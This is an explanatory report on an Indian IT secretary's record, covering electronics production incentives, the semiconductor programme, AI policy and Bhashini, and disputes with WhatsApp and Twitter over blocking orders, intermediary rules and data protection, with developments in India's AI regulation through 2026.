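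Suppose a company sold Rs 10 billion of eligible phones in the base year and Rs 60 billion in the first year of the scheme. Its additional sales are Rs 50 billion, and 6 percent of that is Rs 3 billion. The company gets the money only if it has also met minimum levels of investment and additional sales. If it sells Rs 60 billion again the next year, the calculation still gives Rs 3 billion, because additional sales are measured from the base year, not the previous year. But the minimum for additional sales rises each year, so a company that stops growing can lose the subsidy.

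Sawhney promoted the electronics incentives in a television interview in about November 2020. He predicted that they would add at least Rs 10.5 trillion of production over five financial years, including about Rs 6.5 trillion of exports, according to ELE Times' *PLI schemes will lead to production worth ₹10.5 lakh crore*. He also expected makers of components and circuit boards to follow the phone companies to India.

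The phone and components scheme has attracted about Rs 141 billion in investment, but a scheme for laptops, tablets and servers that began in 2021 has attracted only Rs 8.5 billion. The government had to relaunch the laptop scheme in 2023 with a larger budget. By August 2025 the government had extended PLI to 14 sectors and approved 806 applications, with a total budget of Rs 1.97 trillion, according to the Press Information Bureau.

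The Internet Governance Forum says that Sawhney worked with industry to grow electronics manufacturing at "over 17%" a year. That is about right over the long run, as production rose from Rs 1.9 trillion in 2014–15 to about Rs 12 trillion in 2025–26, an average of 18 percent a year, not adjusted for inflation. Growth during his term was probably slower. Official figures show production rising from about Rs 3.9 trillion in 2017–18 to Rs 6.4 trillion in 2021–22, or roughly 13 percent a year. The Forum's figure may cover a period that began before he arrived.

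Economists mainly criticise PLI for rewarding assembly. Mathew (2024), in *India’s electronics industry poised for transformation with new incentives for component makers*, writes that the incentives helped India achieve scale in final electronics assembly. Raghuram Rajan, a former central bank governor, argued with two colleagues in 2023 that India was importing so many phone parts that its gains from exporting phones might be illusory. The government pays the subsidy on the phone's full price, however little of that price comes from work done in India. If imported parts made up 80 percent of the additional sales in the example above, the company would have added only Rs 10 billion of value in India, and the Rs 3 billion subsidy would be 30 percent of that.

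Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister at MeitY, replied that Rajan had wrongly treated all imported electronic parts as if they went into phones. Supporters of PLI also argue that parts makers only come once there are large assembly plants to supply, much as Sawhney had predicted. That is reasonable, but the government evidently doubted it would happen fast enough without help, because in 2025 it created a separate subsidy for components. By the end of September that year, companies had promised to invest Rs 1.15 trillion under the new scheme, nearly twice the target, according to the Press Information Bureau. These are still promises, and it will take several years to see how much of a phone's value India can produce.

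### The semiconductor programme

On 15 December 2021 the Cabinet approved a Rs 760 billion programme, worth about $10 billion, to bring chip making to India. The country had many chip designers but no large commercial chip factory. Such factories cost billions of dollars, and other governments were already subsidising them. The government offered to pay up to half the cost of an approved chip or display factory and a smaller share for plants that package and test chips. It also offered separate support for chip design and set up the India Semiconductor Mission to assess proposals.

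ET Edge says that Sawhney "steered the design and rollout" of the mission. He was Secretary while the ministry prepared the programme, so he probably played a large part in designing it, but he retired about ten weeks after the Cabinet's decision, which left him little time for the rollout. The ministry received the first applications before he left, but none of the three proposals for chip factories in that round went ahead. The government later made the terms more generous, and by August 2025 it had approved ten projects worth about Rs 1.6 trillion.

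## What did he do and say about artificial intelligence and online platforms?

Sawhney's published statements on artificial intelligence (AI) are few and short, and almost all are about its benefits. He retired nine months before ChatGPT was released, and made these statements between 2018 and 2020, when Indian officials mostly thought of AI as a tool for recognising images, answering routine questions or making predictions from government data.

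### His statements on AI

On 18 January 2018 the ministry held a workshop on AI for officials, academics and companies such as Google, IBM and Nvidia. *Deliberation on AI in Governance*, Philip's article in a government computing magazine, summarises Sawhney's speech in two sentences. Sawhney said that AI was important for economic growth and for solving India's social problems, and that the country needed a national framework for AI research involving industry, universities and government. It was the minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, who raised data security. Two of Sawhney's old colleagues from Hyderabad also attended: R. Chandrashekhar, who now led the software industry association NASSCOM, and Narendra Ahuja, the first Director of IIIT Hyderabad.

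His next recorded statements were about RAISE 2020, an AI summit that the ministry organised with NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. He chaired a meeting with companies on 26 February 2020 to prepare for it (NeGD, 2020). He said there that a "data-rich environment" like India could become "the world's leading AI laboratory", according to India Education Diary's *Government of India announces Maiden Summit on Artificial Intelligence*. The pandemic then delayed the summit from April to October and moved it online. In a September press release, *Prime Minister Narendra Modi to inaugurate the summit* (Embassy of India, Cairo, 2020), Sawhney called AI "a catalyst across industries" and listed the summit's ten topics, which included responsible AI and the future of work. He didn't mention risks in either area.

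These remarks may not be Sawhney's own words. The September release also quotes Amitabh Kant, the head of NITI Aayog, who said that India could become "the AI laboratory of the world". Kant also used the phrases "data-rich environment" and "eventually transform lives globally", both of which Sawhney had used in February. The same press team most likely drafted both men's remarks, so the quotations are better evidence of the government's message than of Sawhney's own views.

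He also spoke at a plenary session called "Artificial Intelligence for Effective Governance". A captioned photograph confirms that he took part but doesn't record what he argued.

In his surviving statements, Sawhney didn't name a specific risk from AI or propose any rules for it. *AI has potential to generate development, says government* reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi, speaking at the summit, called for protection against non-state groups using AI as a weapon. Sawhney discussed privacy at some length when he defended the contact-tracing app Aarogya Setu, but his argument was about location data and had little to do with AI.

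### The ministry's AI plans

In February 2018 two parts of the government started planning for AI at almost the same time. The finance minister's budget speech asked NITI Aayog to set up a national AI programme, according to NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. On 8 February a meeting of the government's top civil servants asked NITI Aayog to write a national strategy as well. NITI Aayog published a discussion paper on 4 June that focused on health, agriculture, education, cities and transport.

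MeitY meanwhile set up four expert committees to prepare its own AI policy framework, according to SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018). One worked on data and shared computing platforms, another on possible national projects, and a third on skills and research. The fourth covered cybersecurity, safety, law and ethics, so the ministry was studying the risks of AI even though its Secretary rarely mentioned them.

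MeitY's *Report of Committee* (2019) names Chandrashekhar as chairman of the committee on skills and research, whose members included professors and an Nvidia executive. The recommendations were the committee's rather than Sawhney's, although his ministry had asked for the advice and would have had to act on it.

The two sets of plans overlapped, since both called for shared computing power and data for Indian researchers. The Indian press reported in 2019 that NITI Aayog wanted about Rs 75 billion for its programme while MeitY sought money for a smaller one. The finance ministry objected to the duplication, and the government asked its principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, to help decide who would do what.

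NITI Aayog also published the government's main papers on responsible AI, in 2021. The government did not approve a large national programme until March 2024, when it gave MeitY the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about Rs 104 billion over five years. The ministry thus eventually got the leading role, two years after Sawhney had left.

The ministry did complete a smaller project during his term. In January 2019 its computing agency, the National Informatics Centre, opened an AI centre to help departments with image recognition, language processing and chatbots. The agency had already tested image analysis for a sanitation campaign, and Prasad hoped that AI would save money by finding duplicate records in public services. Informatics' *NIC's Centre of Excellence in 'Artificial Intelligence' inaugurated by Hon'ble Union Minister* (2019) lists Sawhney among the guests but doesn't quote him.

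On 30 May 2020 Prasad launched a national AI portal, which the ministry built with NASSCOM to collect news, research and learning material. The ministry and NASSCOM also ran FutureSkills PRIME, a programme to retrain IT workers in ten areas, including AI. It had attracted more than 1.65 million candidates by February 2024, according to a government answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament.

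Profiles of Sawhney contain little about his AI work. The Internet Governance Forum credits him with contributing to national strategies on blockchain and additive manufacturing (3D printing), but does not list one on AI. His profile on the AI portal IndiaAI does not mention any AI work.

The exception is Bhashini, a language technology programme that ET Edge says he "guided". India has 22 officially recognised languages besides English, and many people cannot easily use a website or form in English or Hindi. Bhashini funds research groups to collect text and recordings in Indian languages and to train AI models on them. It then offers the models to government departments and companies to use in their own services. For a spoken question, one model turns the speech into text, another translates it, and a third can read the answer aloud in the speaker's language. An error in the first step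 carries through to the others, which is one reason the programme needs many recordings of different accents and dialects.

The finance minister announced the translation mission behind Bhashini in her February 2021 budget speech, a year before Sawhney retired. Modi launched Bhashini publicly in July 2022, four months after Sawhney left. ET Edge's word "guided" is therefore plausible for the planning and early research, but most of what the public could use came later.

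### WhatsApp and the remarks of August 2018

Sawhney's record on online platforms is clearer. In mid-2018, mobs in several Indian states killed people after false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. The ministry wrote to the company twice in July to demand action. WhatsApp, which had more than 200 million users in India, responded by labelling forwarded messages and limiting how many chats a user could forward a message to at once.

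At a telecoms conference on 7 August, reporters asked Sawhney about the platforms. He said the ministry was in regular contact with them and raised any concerns it had. "We expect all platforms to behave in a responsible manner", he said, especially those with many users, because people needed confidence in the services they used. According to Business Standard's *Social media with large user base should behave responsibly* (2018), WhatsApp had told the government that it was building a local team but had not agreed to identify the original senders of messages. Sawhney said only that the ministry was "looking into" the reply.

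The volunteer-written biography says he has been "vocal" about the right use of social media, citing only this report. "Vocal" overstates the few mild sentences he said on the sidelines of a conference. Other officials used stronger language. Before the 2019 election, Gopalakrishnan S., a joint secretary at MeitY, said that technology companies "cannot escape responsibility" for harmful content, according to Madhyamam's *Tech firms must take responsibility for its content*.

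The ministry clashed with WhatsApp again in January 2021, over a new privacy policy that would let WhatsApp share more data with its parent company, Facebook. The ministry asked WhatsApp to withdraw the policy, objecting that Indian users had to accept it or leave while Europeans had stronger protection. WhatsApp replied that personal messages would stay encrypted and that the changes mainly concerned messages to businesses. It later told the Delhi High Court that, until India had a data protection law, it would not restrict the accounts of people who refused the policy.

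### Twitter and the power to block

As IT secretary, Sawhney had formal power over the blocking of online content. Under rules from 2009, a committee of officials examines requests to block websites, accounts or posts, for example on grounds of national security or public order. The IT secretary must approve the committee's recommendation before the ministry can issue the order. In an emergency, the secretary can order a temporary block first, and the committee considers it within 48 hours. The ministry used its blocking powers in June 2020 to ban TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, after a border clash in which 20 Indian soldiers died.

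The most direct account of Sawhney confronting a company comes from early 2021, when farmers were holding large protests against new agricultural laws. On 31 January the ministry ordered Twitter to block about 250 accounts and posts, many of which used a hashtag accusing Prime Minister Modi of planning a genocide of farmers. Twitter blocked them but restored them within hours. The government then sent a list of nearly 1,200 more accounts, which it said were linked to Pakistan or Sikh separatists.

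Twitter published its response on 10 February. It had suspended more than 500 accounts for breaking its own rules and had hidden others from users in India. But it refused to act against journalists, news organisations, activists and politicians, because it believed doing so would violate their right to free expression under Indian law.

Sawhney met two of Twitter's senior executives online the same day. In the ministry's account, he expressed deep disappointment and told them that Twitter had to obey Indian law regardless of its own rules. He argued that an order to remove inflammatory material was of little use if a company took days to obey it. He also accused Twitter of a double standard, saying it had acted more firmly after the attack on the United States Capitol that January than after protesters stormed the Red Fort in Delhi. He said that India valued criticism but that its constitution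 allowed reasonable restrictions on free speech. Twitter blocked most of the listed accounts soon afterwards.

He had a point about procedure, because a company that thinks an order is unlawful can challenge it in court, and Twitter had restored the accounts instead. But users had less protection than this suggests, because the 2009 rules keep blocking requests confidential and the ministry often dealt only with the platform. One of the accounts blocked on 1 February belonged to *The Caravan*, an established news magazine, and its editors had no published reasons they could contest.

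Twitter sued in July 2022 over a group of orders issued between February 2021 and February 2022, all while Sawhney was Secretary. The Karnataka High Court ruled for the government in June 2023 and ordered the company to pay Rs 5 million. Twitter, by then called X, appealed.

### The 2021 rules for online intermediaries

The government published new rules for online services on 25 February 2021, two weeks after the meeting with Twitter. MeitY had released a draft for comment in December 2018. MeitY administers the part of the rules on content that users post, as a minister told the Rajya Sabha (2024), while the information ministry oversees the part on online news and streaming.

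Indian law generally protects an "intermediary", such as a social network, from liability for what its users post. The 2021 rules added conditions to this protection. A service had to remove unlawful content within 36 hours of an order from a court or the government. Social media services with more than five million registered users in India also had to appoint three officers living in the country, including one who could be personally prosecuted if the company broke the rules.

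In 2018 Sawhney had singled out services with many users, as the rules do. This shows that he and the ministry had similar ideas, but not that he wrote the rules. Prasad and the information minister presented them to the public and did most of the defending.

WhatsApp objected most to a rule that large messaging services must be able to identify the first person in India to send a particular message. It sued in the Delhi High Court in May 2021. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. It argued that it would have to keep some record of every message, because it could not know in advance which one the police would ask about, and that this would violate the privacy of hundreds of millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

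The government answered that privacy was a fundamental right but not an absolute one. It would ask for a sender's identity only in serious cases, such as child sexual abuse or threats to national security, and only when less intrusive methods had failed. WhatsApp would not have to reveal the content of any other message.

One suggestion was to give each message a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from its text. If the police found an illegal message, they could calculate its code and ask WhatsApp who had sent that code first. But changing a single character produces a completely different code, so a careful criminal could easily avoid detection. And someone who copied a rumour from another app into WhatsApp would look like its author. The government's limits on when it could ask were meaningful, but as WhatsApp pointed out, the company would still have to collect the records before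 anyone asked. In 2024 the company's lawyer told the court that WhatsApp would leave India if it had to break its encryption.

Civil liberties groups had broader objections. The Internet Freedom Foundation argued that the rules gave the government powers that Parliament had never put in the underlying 2000 law. Three United Nations human rights experts also wrote to India in June 2021 with concerns about privacy and free expression. The government replied that the rules gave ordinary users a way to complain, and that it had consulted widely in 2018. It had done so on the rules for user content, but the 2018 draft did not contain the rules for news and streaming.

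Twitter was slow to appoint the required officers, and in July 2021 the government told a court that the company had lost its legal protection. By August the government accepted that Twitter was complying.

### The draft data protection law

In July 2017, a month after Sawhney arrived, the ministry set up a committee under B.N. Srikrishna to draft India's first general data protection law. Ajay Kumar, an additional secretary, represented the ministry on the committee, so Sawhney was not one of the drafters.

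The committee delivered its bill in July 2018. The bill would give people rights over their data, require companies to have a lawful reason to use it, and create an authority to enforce the rules. Companies would also have to keep a copy of personal data in India. Foreign technology firms said this would be expensive and would not make data safer. The committee thought local copies would help the police get evidence and help India develop AI.

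The government dropped much of the storage requirement from the bill it introduced in Parliament in December 2019. But the bill gave the government wider power to exempt its own agencies from the law, and Srikrishna warned that this could lead to an "Orwellian state". The government defended the exemptions as necessary for security and public order. A parliamentary committee spent two years on the bill and proposed 81 amendments. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022, five months after Sawhney retired. A year later, Parliament passed a shorter law that kept broad exemptions for the state.

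### India's approach since 2022

For several years after Sawhney left, the government kept relying on existing law for AI. In November 2025 it published guidelines that, according to the Vice President of India's *72nd Founders Day 5th Dr Rajendra Prasad Memorial Lecture*, shifted the focus of policy from applications towards safeguards and governance. The next month it told Parliament that India did not yet need a single AI law, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports.

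The government has tightened the 2021 rules. They now define AI-generated content, and since February 2026 they have required platforms to remove it within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the current IT secretary, said that new rules under old laws had been enough for early problems such as deepfakes but that "we may need to make a new law". Kumar (2026) reports in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* that he gave no timetable. Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports that Krishnan later said even the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now controlling access to some advanced models. He wanted safeguards that would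 not stifle innovation.

On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, who is still the minister, promised a consultation paper within a month. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reported that it would focus on safety and also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity and psychological harm. The paper is now late, and the ministry has cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).
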